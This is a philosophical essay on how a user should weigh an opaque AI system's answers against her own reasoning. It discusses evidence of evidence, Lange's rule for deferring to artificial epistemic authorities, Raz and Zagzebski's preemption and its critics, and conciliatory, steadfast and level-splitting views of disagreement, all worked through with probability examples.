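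The example works because one fact can make a second more likely, and the second can make a third more likely, without the first making the third more likely. Roche and Shogenji (2014), in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, give an everyday case. Academic philosophers are more likely than most people to have a doctorate, and people with doctorates are more likely to be well paid, but it does not follow that academic philosophers are more likely to be well paid.

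Feldman retreated to a weaker principle: if you have evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim, then you have *some* evidence for it. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, show that this is true but trivial. If you know that a card is black, you also know that it is either black or an ace. Taken alone, this second fact would raise the probability of an ace from 1 in 13 to 1 in 7, because four of the 28 cards that fit it are aces. But you also know that the card is black, so the probability stays at 1 in 13.

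Tal and Comesaña think that Fitelson's example misses the principle that matters. The card's colour is evidence for one particular thing that John might know, but not that *some* true fact would establish that the card is an ace. Such a fact exists only if the card is an ace, and the colour leaves that as likely as before. Tal and Comesaña therefore apply the principle to evidence that supporting evidence of some kind exists. This suits the user of an opaque system, who doesn't know which facts lie behind the output.

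Tal and Comesaña's version still needs a restriction. If you learn that there is evidence that it rained in a certain place a million years ago, but also that it did not rain there, you learn that the evidence is misleading. They exclude such cases by requiring that what you learn must not defeat the support that the existence of evidence would otherwise provide.

Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, a reply under the same title, thinks this condition is too weak and defends one that he had proposed earlier. It draws on the idea of screening off. One fact screens off another when, given the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. Write H for the claim, R for the source's report, and K for "the source's evidence makes H highly probable". Roche requires that once you know whether K is true, the report does not count against H:

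$$P(H \mid K, R) \geq P(H \mid K) \quad \text{and} \quad P(H \mid \text{not-}K, R) \geq P(H \mid \text{not-}K)$$

If the report makes K more likely, K makes H more likely, and both inequalities hold, then the rules of probability imply that the report makes H more likely.

To show that Tal and Comesaña's condition does not guarantee this, Roche invents a colleague who is confident that a departmental meeting is at 3.30. You already give 3.30 a credence of 85%. His confidence makes it more likely that he has strong evidence for 3.30, with a rise from 67% to 90%, and if he does have strong evidence, 3.30 is 90% likely. Yet on Roche's figures, learning that he is confident should lower your credence to 81%. Whenever this colleague is confident without good evidence he is wrong, while the things he is unsure about are nearly always true. A chatbot that sounded sure of itself mostly when it had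 made something up would resemble him. (McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, denies that Roche's objection succeeds but offers another that he thinks does.)

Moretti's *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* applies Roche's condition to a layperson who learns only that an expert has asserted a claim. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that the layperson then has a reason to believe the claim but no evidence that it is true. Moretti replies that in ordinary cases an expert's assertion makes it more likely that the expert has good evidence, which in turn makes the claim more likely to be true. Once we know whether the expert has good evidence, the assertion does not count against the claim, so it is evidence for the claim.

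Moretti allows for exceptions. An expert might speak up only when her colleagues have found weak evidence against her view, in which case her speaking up is slight evidence against it. He also sets aside the social sciences, because a leading economist who publicly predicts a fall in share prices may cause one.

The same reasoning applies to a user who learns only that a reliable system found support for a claim. She learns which way to move her credence but not how far, and the right change may be tiny. Some evidence exists for almost any claim, including false ones, so she needs to ask how often the system would report support if the claim were false. Suppose a literature-search tool reports support for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a report of support should raise a credence of 50% only to about 54%.

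Eder and Brössel think the debate went wrong by treating evidence of evidence as ordinary first-order evidence. They treat it as higher-order evidence about someone's epistemic state, which they describe by the evidence she has and the way she reasons from it. That is a natural way to think about the detectives, but with an opaque system we may have to use its track record in place of both.

### Lange's rule for deferring

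Lange offers a rule that a user can follow without numbers. It applies to what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, systems that are much better placed than the user to find the truth in some domain and have shown that they are. He arrives at the rule through three standard objections to preemption, all of which he thinks are stronger when the authority is a machine.

One objection is that even the best authority can overlook reasons that a layperson has. Lange adds that a system's success rate can mislead users into assuming it has already taken their reasons into account. Another objection is that people who have learnt to trust a corrupt community's authorities may become unable to question them. Hesitation or contradiction can reveal that a human authority is unreliable, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. Finally, a person who replaces her own reasons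 with an authority's verdict gives up the basis of her belief. A system that doesn't explain its output gives her no new basis, so a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis comes to depend on the system without understanding the case.

Under Lange's rule, the user withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

1. The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
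2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she defers.

Lange claims three advantages for this account. Experts who have to watch for the four situations must stay involved, which makes them less likely to lose their skills. Because someone has to watch, the account also supports human control of AI on grounds of accuracy, in addition to the usual moral grounds of responsibility and autonomy. Finally, it explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system with a poor record or secret training data, even though others might attribute the distrust to a dislike of new technology. He concedes that few current systems would qualify as authorities. Medical-imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous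 clinical validation come closest.

The claim about skills is the least secure because it is a prediction about behaviour. A radiologist who defers whenever she sees no warning sign may get little practice at reading scans. The argument for human control depends on whether people correctly recognise the four situations more often than they wrongly think they are in one.

### Weighing, or replacement with exceptions?

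Suppose the system in the running example returns "yes" for a photograph and the user thinks the answer is "no". Testers have validated the system on photographs of this kind, nobody has found a bias in it, no other authority has given an opinion, and she has seen only the same photograph. None of Lange's four situations applies, so she defers. If deferring means adopting the system's 90%, her own answer has made no difference, as preemption requires. If it means ending up at 69%, she has weighed the two answers, and "defer" is misleading. Lange describes his view as "partial aggregation" and says that users should integrate outputs with their own reasoning, but his rule "otherwise, U defers to AEA" gives that reasoning no role when none of the four situations applies.

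Most of the exceptions don't distinguish his rule from preemption either. Lange defines AI preemption as a view about recognised authorities within a domain. Defenders of preemption can agree that a user should not defer to a system that is outside its domain or has turned out to be biased, because such a system is not an authority on the question. When two authorities disagree, she can't let both replace her reasons. The fourth exception is the only one in which she keeps her own reasons against a system that is still an authority, and it covers less than the total evidence view does. Although her "no" in response to the photograph is not new evidence, since the system had the same picture, it still changes the odds by a factor of 4 because she and the system make their mistakes on different photographs.

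Lange could defend the rule as a way to choose an answer rather than set a credence. He describes the user as deciding whether to believe a claim or its negation, and in the running example the system's answer is the better choice whether or not she weighs her own. The exceptions would then be situations in which weighing might favour the other answer. This defence works well for conflicting authorities. If a second system, equally reliable and independent of the first, returns "no", its ratio of 9 against cancels the first system's ratio of 9 in favour. That leaves the user 80% confident in her own answer, as if she had deferred to neither system.

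Even so, the rule does not allow for agreement to raise her confidence from 90% to 97%, as it should. It also gives the wrong result for the face that left her 95% sure, unless Lange says that the system has no authority over her on faces she finds so easy. He could say this, but she would then have to compare her reliability with the system's on each kind of face, which is most of the calculation the rule was meant to let her avoid. The rule as he states it is replacement with exceptions, but a user who accepts the total evidence view can still use his four situations as a list of occasions when her own evidence is most likely to change the answer.

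### What the system has already counted

Lange's fourth exception requires the user to judge whether the output already reflects her reason, which she can't check if the system is opaque. She may count the reason twice if she adds it, or ignore good evidence if she leaves it out.

Lange suggests that she give the system the reason and ask for a new assessment, or weigh the reason against the output herself. Asking again has limited value. A program that accepts only photographs cannot use the information. If a chatbot gives the same answer, it may have already taken the fact into account, or the fact may have had no effect. If it changes its answer, that may be only because the user pushed back.

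A user can often know what information a system received even if she can't follow how it used it. Suppose a system estimates the age of a person in a photograph, and the user recognises the person as someone from her class at school. The user was 30 when the picture was taken. The system received only the image, so she can safely combine what she knows with its estimate. If she notices wrinkles round the person's eyes, she should assume that the system had that information too.

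The forum post *Deference for Bayesians* makes the same kind of judgement about human experts, arguing that they rely too heavily on published studies. When the British government delayed second doses of COVID-19 vaccines, expert groups such as the World Health Organization objected because the trial of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine had tested only a shorter gap. The post argues that what scientists knew about other vaccines and the immune system already made a sharp loss of protection unlikely. On this view, a person should trust experts on what the published studies show and treat that as one input to her own judgement.

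She can be wrong, however, about what a source has left out. The same post criticises leading health bodies for claiming early in the pandemic that masks did not work. A commenter replied that virtually all of the advice people summarised this way had told infected people to wear masks. If so, anyone who "corrected" the advice by adding the obvious point that masks catch droplets would have been adding something the experts had already taken into account.

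A user of a large language model may have no idea whether a particular fact was in the training data or influenced the answer, but she can still put limits on her credence. Suppose she has a reason that counts against the system's "yes" by a factor of 4. If the answer does not already reflect this reason, and the reason is independent of the system's errors, her credence in "yes" should be 69%. If the answer already reflects the reason, properly weighted, and the system is still right 90% of the time on such questions, her credence should be 90%. If, after considering everything, she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, her credence should be halfway between the two figures, at about 80%.

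## Replacing one's own reasons with the output

Preemption, the rival to the total evidence view, comes from Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher who used it to explain what people do when they accept someone's authority to tell them how to act.

### From orders to beliefs

Suppose two people ask an arbitrator to settle a quarrel over money. If each then reconsiders the quarrel and complies only if he agrees with her ruling, there was no point in asking her. Her ruling gives them a reason to comply and replaces the reasons they asked her to weigh. Raz calls such a reason preemptive. His "normal justification thesis" is, roughly, that a person has legitimate authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following her directives than by judging those reasons yourself.

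Linda Zagzebski extended this theory to belief in a 2012 book. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, quotes her preemption condition, which says that if an authority believes p, that fact gives me a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p and is not ...". The condition covers reasons both for and against p. Raz's version is narrower. It sets aside only the reasons against doing what the authority directs, so someone who obeys the law against killing may still refrain because killing is wrong. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, pairs preemption with content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed something else, I would have had reason to believe that instead.

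According to Zagzebski, another person's belief has this authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by adopting it than by working out an answer myself. The user in the running example can easily make that judgement, since the system is right 90% of the time and she is right 80%.

### The track-record argument

This comparison does not yet explain why she should ignore her own reasons instead of giving them a small weight. For that Zagzebski relies on an argument of Raz's about an investor who must decide whether to sell some shares. He knows nothing about his financial adviser except that she makes the right decision more often than he does. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, sets out the reasoning, which for a yes/no question comes to this:

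1. The authority is right more often than I am.
2. When we agree, it makes no difference whose answer I accept.
3. So when we disagree, the authority must be right more often than I am.
4. If I sometimes overrule the authority, I therefore replace better answers with worse ones on average.
5. So I will be right most often if I never overrule it.

In the running example, the user and the system disagree on 260 of the 1,000 questions, and the system is right on 180 of those. If she always follows the system, she gets 900 questions right. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she gets 800. If she tosses a coin at each disagreement, she can expect to get 850. The number of disagreements depends on the assumption that she and the system err independently, but the three totals hold without it. A user who overrules the system in a random share of disagreements can expect to score between 80%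 and 90%.

The fourth step fails if she can choose when to overrule the system. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions show faces that she finds easy. She is right on 190 of these and 610 of the rest, so her total is still 800. The system is right on 90% of both kinds, and their errors are still independent within each kind. They will disagree on 28 of the easy faces, and she will be right on 19 of those. If she overrules the system only on those 28, she gets 910 questions right, compared with 900 for the system alone and 800 for her alone.

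The argument works for Raz's investor because he knows only that his adviser has the better record, so he cannot tell when to overrule the adviser. It therefore does not show that every policy of overruling a better source lowers accuracy. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI users can tell when to overrule an output.

### An answer is not a credence

Sarah Wright argues in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) that epistemic authority differs too much from political authority for Raz's arguments to carry over. Keren identifies one important difference, which is that someone deciding what to believe can suspend judgement. The investor must either sell or keep his shares, since putting off the decision amounts to keeping them.

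If the user in the running example accepts the answers on which she and the system agree and suspends judgement on the others, she ends up with 20 false beliefs instead of 100, but gives up 180 true ones. Suspending judgement is better if a false belief does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a true belief does good, because she loses 180 true beliefs to avoid 80 false ones. Zagzebski names both truth and the avoidance of error as goals, and the best policy for one may not be the best for the other.

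*Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* (Ward 2016) reports her reply that an authority better placed to find the truth is presumably also better placed to judge when to withhold belief. That may be true of a careful scientist, but a system that can return only "yes" or "no" never withholds an answer, so its user has to decide for herself when to suspend judgement.

Ward's main objection is that belief comes in degrees. Someone else's answer may be more likely to be right than mine and still not be likely enough to believe. Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to get a question wrong, and Sue, a student who is only slightly less likely to get it wrong. Al would gain a little accuracy by copying Sue, but he would not be justified in believing her. Zagzebski accepts that her principle needs a qualification for such cases.

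Ward thinks courts have made a similar mistake. In the English case *R v Dallagher*, a witness who claimed expertise in ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on a murder victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. DNA from the mark was later found not to be Dallagher's. The witness may well have known more about ear prints than the jurors did, but they had no evidence that justified sharing his certainty.

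A defender of preemption might say that a layperson should adopt the authority's credence as well as its answer. In Popowicz's example, the authority's credence in p is 0.78. If a layperson also counts her own reasons against p, her credence will fall below the authority's, even though the authority is more likely to be right. An opaque system that answers only "yes" gives no credence to adopt, so the user would have to use its 90% record.

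We can test that policy by measuring how far her credences are from the truth. Her score is the average squared difference between her credence in each claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. If she gives every output a credence of 90%, her score is 0.090. If she also weighs her own answer, her credence is 97% when she agrees with the system and 69% when she disagrees, and her score falls to about 0.075. In this example the track-record argument is right about which answer she should choose, but it gives her no reason to ignore her own answer when she sets her credence.

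### Preemption through trust or defeat

Keren rejects Zagzebski's use of the argument but accepts preemption, which he bases on trust. Parents who fill the house with cameras to watch the babysitter do not trust her, because trusting someone means seeing her trustworthiness as a reason against such precautions. Keren thinks that weighing all the other evidence can be a similar precaution. If Trevor says "Trust me" and you believe him, he can't complain that you didn't consider the rest of your evidence, but Esther could make that complaint if she had given you strong evidence for the same claim.

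Keren also revises the account of what an authority provides. A government that tells everyone to drive on the left can create a duty that nobody had before, but an expert who has no good reason to believe p can't give one to anyone else. She can only pass on the support of reasons she already has, so the layperson must be justified in thinking that she has some.

In *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, Jäger denies that trust supports preemption. One reason for doubt is that trust comes in degrees, so a patient who seeks a second opinion may still trust her doctor a good deal. Keren's account also fits opaque systems badly, because if Koskinen is right, people can rely on such systems but cannot trust them in the full sense. A user may also be unable to tell whether a system has anything like a good reason for its answer.

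Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, explain preemption as undercutting defeat, as in the earlier example of the red lamp shining on the wall. On their account, when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically also learns that someone has assessed her evidence better than she can. This undercuts her own evidence, so she should stop relying on it directly.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. This conflicts with her everyday experience, but Einstein knew about everyday experience and could weigh it better than she can. If she adds it to his verdict, her credence will differ at least slightly from his. A credence that differs from his for this reason is probably irrational, so she should leave her experience out. Grundmann applies this argument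 only where the layperson has no reason to believe any of the following:

- She has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- The expert relied on reasons from outside his field.
- The evidence allows more than one rational response.

The user in the running example seems to meet these conditions when she and the system judge the same photograph. But she differs from someone looking at a wall under a red lamp. The wall would look red whether it was red or white, so its appearance has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even after she has seen the output, her own "no" is still four times as likely when "no" is correct as when it is wrong. Her answer would stop mattering only if the output screened it off.

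Grundmann could reply that under preemption she may not reason from the wrinkles in the photograph but may treat her own verdict as a reading from a second, less accurate instrument. That position is consistent, but it would leave her at 97% or 69%, the same figures as the total evidence view, so the two views would differ only in how they describe her reasoning.

### Giving up good reasons

Preemption looks especially odd when the authority agrees with you, as Jäger emphasises in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Popowicz describes the complaint as being about "unhinging" a belief from its proper basis, the reasons that support it.

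Katherine Dormandy develops the point with a botanist who tells hikers that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians. Suppose one hiker had already concluded this from her own reading. According to preemption, she should base her belief only on the botanist's word. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, her belief loses its only basis, even though her reading was good. Keren argues that adding one's own reasons to an authority's verdict counts them twice, because the authority has probably considered them too. Dormandy replies that the hiker's reading is still independent information for her, since exposing the botanist would not discredit it.

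Dormandy's own proposal is that people should keep the reasons that support an authority's belief, while reasons against it lose all their force. This can't be right about credences in cases like the running example. After a "yes" from the system, the user's credence is 90%. If she then consults her own judgement, there is a 74% chance that it agrees and a 26% chance that it doesn't. The credences she would reach must average out at the one she started with:

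$$0.74 \times \frac{36}{37} + 0.26 \times \frac{9}{13} = 0.90$$

If agreement would raise the user's credence above 90%, disagreement must lower it below 90%. If, as Dormandy could insist, a true authority is so superior that the user's own "no" should not move her at all, then her own "yes" should not move her either.

Dormandy is still right that independent reasons can make a belief more stable even if they do not raise its credence. Polls of 100 people and of 100,000 people may both show half the voters on one side, but ten more interviews could noticeably change only the smaller poll's result. Similarly, a user who remembers why she herself thought "yes" still has those reasons if the developers later withdraw the system as faulty.

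Jäger is also concerned with understanding. Popowicz describes Jäger's idea of a Socratic authority, who helps people understand a subject instead of just giving them true beliefs about it. A person who wants to understand has to work with her own reasons. Zagzebski accepts some loss here, since when one can't have both, she prefers having more true beliefs to having beliefs that reflect all one's reasons. A defender of preemption can add that it restricts what may settle a question, not what a person may think about. A medical student can accept a consultant's diagnosis and still go through the symptoms to see how they fit.

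### Bad authorities and obvious errors

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against authorities who do not deserve their trust. Someone raised in a corrupt community may have learnt to regard its pastor as an authority. If he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, and she replaces her own reasons with his word, she has no reasons left for objecting. Lackey raises a similar problem about predatory experts, such as a doctor who passes off abuse as treatment. A patient who sets aside her own sense that something is wrong loses her best warning. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey concludes that neither always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's is a good general policy.

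Zagzebski replies that a person can stop regarding someone as an authority. If your physician tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, the advice can show that he is no authority on the matter. Grundmann thinks this reply is inconsistent with preemption. If the physician's verdict has removed all force from your medical reasons, you cannot use those reasons to dismiss him. You would need a reason from outside his field. You would have one if he prescribed 40,000 pills an hour, because nobody needs medical knowledge to see that taking that many is physically impossible. A patient in terrible pain can also reject a doctor's claim that she feels none, since she knows about her pain by introspection, which the doctor can't use to detect it.

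Grundmann resists the simpler rule that laypeople may reject whatever strikes them as absurd, because some absurd-sounding claims are true. For example, if someone added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly round the equator, it would stand 1.9 metres off the ground on average (12 divided by 2π). People tend to guess that the gap would be almost nothing.

A user who weighs evidence can handle both sorts of case without a special rule. If she gives a claim a credence of one in a million, a "yes" with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises her credence only to about nine in a million. She should weigh her sense of absurdity by how reliable it is on questions of the same kind, so she should give it little weight where people's intuitions are usually wrong, as with the rope.

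Grundmann can also avoid some bad results by requiring an expert to be more reliable than the layperson with a particular method. An astronomer can predict a comet's return better than other people, but she is no better at seeing that it has appeared. Likewise, a user may reject the label "toaster" for a seagull if the classifier is no better than she is at recognising seagulls. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also defends a narrower preemption thesis, on which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. But the more a defender narrows the thesis, the more the user has to judge for herself when it applies.

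### Machines as authorities

Rico Hauswald argues that epistemic authority depends on being well placed to provide reliable knowledge, not on having beliefs. Lange draws on his work to argue that some AI systems could be artificial epistemic authorities. If belief and an intention to communicate were necessary, current systems would probably not qualify. Lange thinks we have reason to reject those requirements because people already use AI systems as authorities.

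Wolkenstein uses the debate to explain why people distrust black boxes in medicine. He suggests that patients fear they would have to let an algorithm's diagnosis replace everything else they believe, as preemption requires, even when their lives depend on it. If preemption is false, they do not have to do this, so the distrust is unjustified.

Wolkenstein thinks a patient can accept an algorithm's diagnosis if the system has proved reliable and she has no other opinion. If her doctor or another test disagrees, she should weigh the two opinions against each other, and if they agree, she can treat this as further support. She should want more safeguards when the stakes are higher, but another algorithm could provide them as well as a person could.

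Wolkenstein acknowledges that he has no empirical evidence that fear of preemption causes the distrust. Even if it does, the argument removes only one reason for distrust. A patient may fear that a hurried clinic will act on the output whatever she believes, and learning that preemption is false would not reassure her.

Other writers deny that medical AI has epistemic authority at all. An argument published in 2026 applies Popowicz's theory that an authority is someone who can take part in a practice of inquiry that others cannot use for themselves. Western medicine looks for causes that it can establish empirically, whereas medical AI offers statistically accurate correlations. The argument concludes that AI should remain one of the doctor's tools until medicine finds a way to incorporate this difference.

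The pneumonia network supports this caution, since its "low risk" rating for asthma patients was accurate but reflected the care they received. The distinction between causes and correlations matters less when a doctor wants to know whether a scan shows a tumour, because an accurate correlation may be all she needs. Calling the system a tool also does not reduce the likelihood ratio of its output.

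Only some of the standard objections to preemption are stronger for opaque machines, contrary to Lange's claim. Keren's point about suspending judgement, Ward's point about degrees of belief, and the arithmetic of agreement and disagreement do not depend on how a source reaches its answers. Obvious errors are also no harder to recognise when the source is opaque, since a user can see that a network has mistaken a seagull for a toaster without looking inside it.

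Opacity matters more when a person would normally ask an authority for reasons. The medical student can ask her consultant to explain a diagnosis, but an opaque system gives her a verdict and no way to understand it. A hiker can ask the botanist whether she noticed the shape of the leaves, but the user of an opaque system may be unable to find out whether a particular fact was taken into account, and so may not know whether Grundmann's conditions for preemption hold.

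Lackey's worries also become more serious, because a developer who wanted to steer users towards false beliefs could hide this inside a system that nobody can read. Independent testers can partly make up for that by running the system on thousands of questions with known answers, which would be impractical with a pastor. But if members of the corrupt community wrote the answer key, a high score would show only that the system's answers match theirs.

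## When the output contradicts the user's own reasoning

Many philosophers who reject preemption still think that a user should lose confidence in her own conclusion when a good source contradicts it. Suppose a user reads a contract to find out whether it lets a customer cancel early, and concludes that it does not. She has reasoned well, and the clauses support "no" to degree 0.99. An opaque system then answers "yes". As in the running example, the system is right on 90% of such questions, while the user, who sometimes misreads contracts, is right on 80%.

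Philosophers defend three responses. Conciliators think she should set aside her reading of the contract and ask how often she is right when she and the system disagree, which would lower her credence in "no" to about 31%. Steadfast philosophers would leave it at 99%, because that is what the clauses support. Level-splitters would also leave it at 99%, but think she should doubt whether that credence is rational.

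### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

The best-known conciliatory rule comes from Elga's *Reflection and disagreement* (2007). When an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence in your own answer should match your "prior conditional probability" of being right. This is the probability you would have assigned before thinking the question through or hearing the adviser's answer, given what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Elga calls this rule the equal weight view because, under it, two people with equally good records, whom philosophers call epistemic peers, should give each other's answers as much weight as their own.

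The circumstances can include how much coffee each person has had, or whether the question invites a mistake that one of them tends to make, but not the reasoning in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why conciliators need this restriction, which is called the Independence principle. Without it, the user could argue that the clauses support "no", that she concluded "no", and that the system must therefore have made the mistake. Someone who had misread the contract could argue the same way and feel just as sure. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, also traces conciliatory views to the idea that you must assess the other side's credentials independently of your own initial reasoning.

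Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view but gives examples that make it attractive. In one, two people consult equally reliable thermometers, and one reads 68 degrees while the other reads 72. Neither person could reasonably favour a reading just because it came from her own thermometer. Elga adds that denying the view leads to an absurd result. If you could treat most disagreements as your adviser's mistakes, you could conclude that you were the better judge merely because the two of you had disagreed.

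### Elga's rule in the running example

Before the user reads the contract, there is a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 that the system will be right and she will be wrong. There is a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 that she will be right and the system wrong. On a yes/no question these are the only ways to disagree, so

$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.08} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

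This is the same 69% that she reached earlier by multiplying odds. The two methods agree partly because the earlier calculation also left out her reasoning. It used only her verdict, "no", with a likelihood ratio of 4 taken from her 80% record rather than from anything in the clauses. They also agree because the example is symmetrical. "Yes" and "no" are equally common and equally easy to get right, so once she knows that she and the system disagree, it makes no difference which of them said "yes".

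On the lopsided questions, where "yes" is correct only one time in ten, who gave which answer makes a large difference. The user and the system still disagree on 260 questions in 1,000, and the system is right on 180 of those. But when the system returns "yes" and she answers "no", which happens 90 times, the system is right only 18 times, or 20%. When the answers are the other way round, it is right 162 times out of 170. A user who considered only that they disagreed would put the probability that the system's "yes" is correct at 69% instead of 20%. Elga's rule lets her consider the base rate and who gave which answer, since she can know both without relying on her reading of the contract.

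Kelly describes equal weight as splitting the difference. On this view, if an agnostic gives God's existence a credence of 0.5 and an atheist gives it 0.1, both should move to 0.3. Averaging works badly in the running example. The user's own reasoning gives "yes" 20% and the system's record gives it 90%, so the average is 55%. That is too low for a source that is right in 180 of 260 disagreements. If both say "yes", averaging 80% and 90% gives 85%, although agreement should raise her credence to 97%. *The Epistemology of Disagreement: Why Not Bayesianism?* instead applies the ordinary rules of probability to disagreement, including cases in which the parties are not peers or their judgements depend on each other.

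Wilson objects in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* that under Elga's rule, the user's final credence can depend on the order in which she gets her evidence. Suppose she finds a letter from the company that counts against "yes" by a factor of 4. If she finds it after the disagreement, her credence in "yes" falls from 69% to 36%. If she had read it before forming her opinion, it would be part of the reasoning she has to set aside, and she would stay at 69%. A conciliator could answer that having the letter is a relevant circumstance, because she is right more often when she has more evidence. That seems correct, but she would then need a record of how often she is right when she has such letters.

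### Objections to conciliation

Under Elga's rule, a user who read the contract perfectly ends up with the same credence as one who misread it and happened to reach the same answer. Kelly thinks this makes rationality too easy, since the careless reader's mistakes no longer count against her once she has adjusted her credence. Christensen replies that the careful reader is still more rational, because both responded properly to the disagreement but only she also responded properly to the contract.

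Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out that someone who always reasons perfectly will become less accurate if she lets doubts about her reasoning lower her confidence. Schoenfield responds by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you need to leave the house at 10.30 but always run late, the best plan to make is to leave at 10.

In the running example, the best plan to follow is "keep your answer if you reasoned well, and otherwise adopt the system's". If we count every right answer as good reasoning, a user who followed this plan perfectly would get 980 of the 1,000 questions right. But a user who thinks she reasoned well every time will never adopt the system's answer. She will get 800 right, as before, whereas she would have got 900 right if she had planned to adopt the system's answer in every disagreement. Horowitz objects that the best plan to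 make may differ from person to person, so comparing plans cannot provide a general defence of conciliation. This is hardly a defect for users of AI systems, because people with different records should respond differently.

Conciliation also seems to undermine itself. Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject. A conciliator who learns this should apparently become less confident in conciliation. But if she gives it up for that reason, she loses her reason for giving it up. Elga answers that a fundamental rule for forming beliefs must not apply to itself. Christensen thinks a person should keep following the rule even when she rationally doubts it, though she may then have beliefs whose rationality she doubts.

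This objection is more serious for a theory of rationality than for the user of a tested system. The user can defend her practice by counting how often she and the system were each right when they disagreed in the past, but theories of disagreement can't be checked against known answers.

The lack of an answer key also limits when a user should conciliate. Suppose a system that does well on contracts returns an answer about the morality of eating meat. Elga argues that if we set aside all our moral beliefs, we would have too little left to judge anyone's reliability about morality. Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two versions of Independence. The first requires you to revise a belief unless you have independent reason to trust yourself, while the second requires it only if you have independent reason to think you are mistaken. They favour the second because the first leads to scepticism.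 The user has independent reason to doubt her reading of contracts, but the system's record on contracts gives her little reason to doubt her view about eating meat.

### Standing by the evidence

Steadfast philosophers point out that the system's "yes" has not changed a word of the contract. In a 2005 paper, Kelly argued that how far two people should move when they disagree depends on whose original opinion better reflects the evidence they share. This does not allow everyone to be stubborn. A user who misread the clauses should change her mind, because they never supported her answer. (Kelly's later view is more moderate and gives a peer's opinion some weight.)

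Michael Titelbaum reaches a similar position from the claim that epistemic akrasia is always irrational. Someone is epistemically akratic if she holds a belief that she judges to be irrational or unsupported by her evidence. Suppose misleading evidence could make it rational for the user to think that the contract requires her to believe "yes" when it actually requires her to believe "no". She would then be akratic if she believed "no", and would violate the real requirement if she believed "yes". Titelbaum concludes that no evidence can make it rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires.

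Declan Smithies agrees about ideal reasoners, who on his account always know what their evidence supports. But he thinks ordinary people don't track their evidence closely enough to hold well-founded beliefs about what it supports. He argues that the best attainable state for someone like the pilot who may be short of oxygen is akratic, so his view of ordinary people is close to that of the level-splitters.

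The main objection to the steadfast view is that it is dogmatic. The user would stay at 99% even though she knows the system is right in most of their disagreements, and acting on that confidence would often harm other people as well as herself. Kelly has replied that dogmatism in such cases is not always irrational. That may be true, but the view still gives her little guidance. Its advice is to believe what the clauses support, which she was already trying to do before the system returned "yes", and she fails at it one time in five without noticing.

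Kelly also doubts that people who disagree must always move towards each other. Suppose you give a hypothesis a credence of 0.7, I give it slightly less on the same evidence, and each of us has always regarded the other's credence as perfectly reasonable. Meeting each other seems to give neither of us a reason to change. A conciliator can deny that such cases exist by accepting the uniqueness thesis, that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim.

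However, Christensen told the philosophy magazine 3:16 that he once thought conciliation and uniqueness were closely related but now thinks they are separate issues. His current account of higher-order evidence, as evidence about the reliability of one's thinking, suggests why. Even if the contract were so vague that both answers were reasonable, the system would still be right in 69% of disagreements.

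### Keeping a belief one doubts

Level-splitters, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson, think the user should apply each kind of evidence to its own question. The clauses are evidence about whether the customer can cancel, so the user should still believe "no". Her record and the system's output are evidence about how well she read the clauses, so she should also doubt that she read them properly. This makes her akratic, but she has not ignored any of her evidence.

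Lasonen-Aarnio's argument for separating the two questions is easiest to see when the evidence logically guarantees the answer, as the total on a restaurant bill guarantees each person's share:

1. The bill entails that each share is $43.
2. Learning that a friend got $45 does not change the bill, so a man who worked out $43 still has evidence that entails $43.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
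4. So rationality requires him to believe that the share is $43.
5. If the disagreement also requires him to suspend judgement, rationality requires him to violate one of its own requirements.

One could try to avoid this result by adding exceptions to the rule about entailment, by ranking rules so that some override others, or by writing a master rule that covers every situation. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that people can have reason to doubt their grasp of these rules too. She asks why the ordinary rule about entailment should not be the one that doubt cannot override, if we must eventually accept some such rule.

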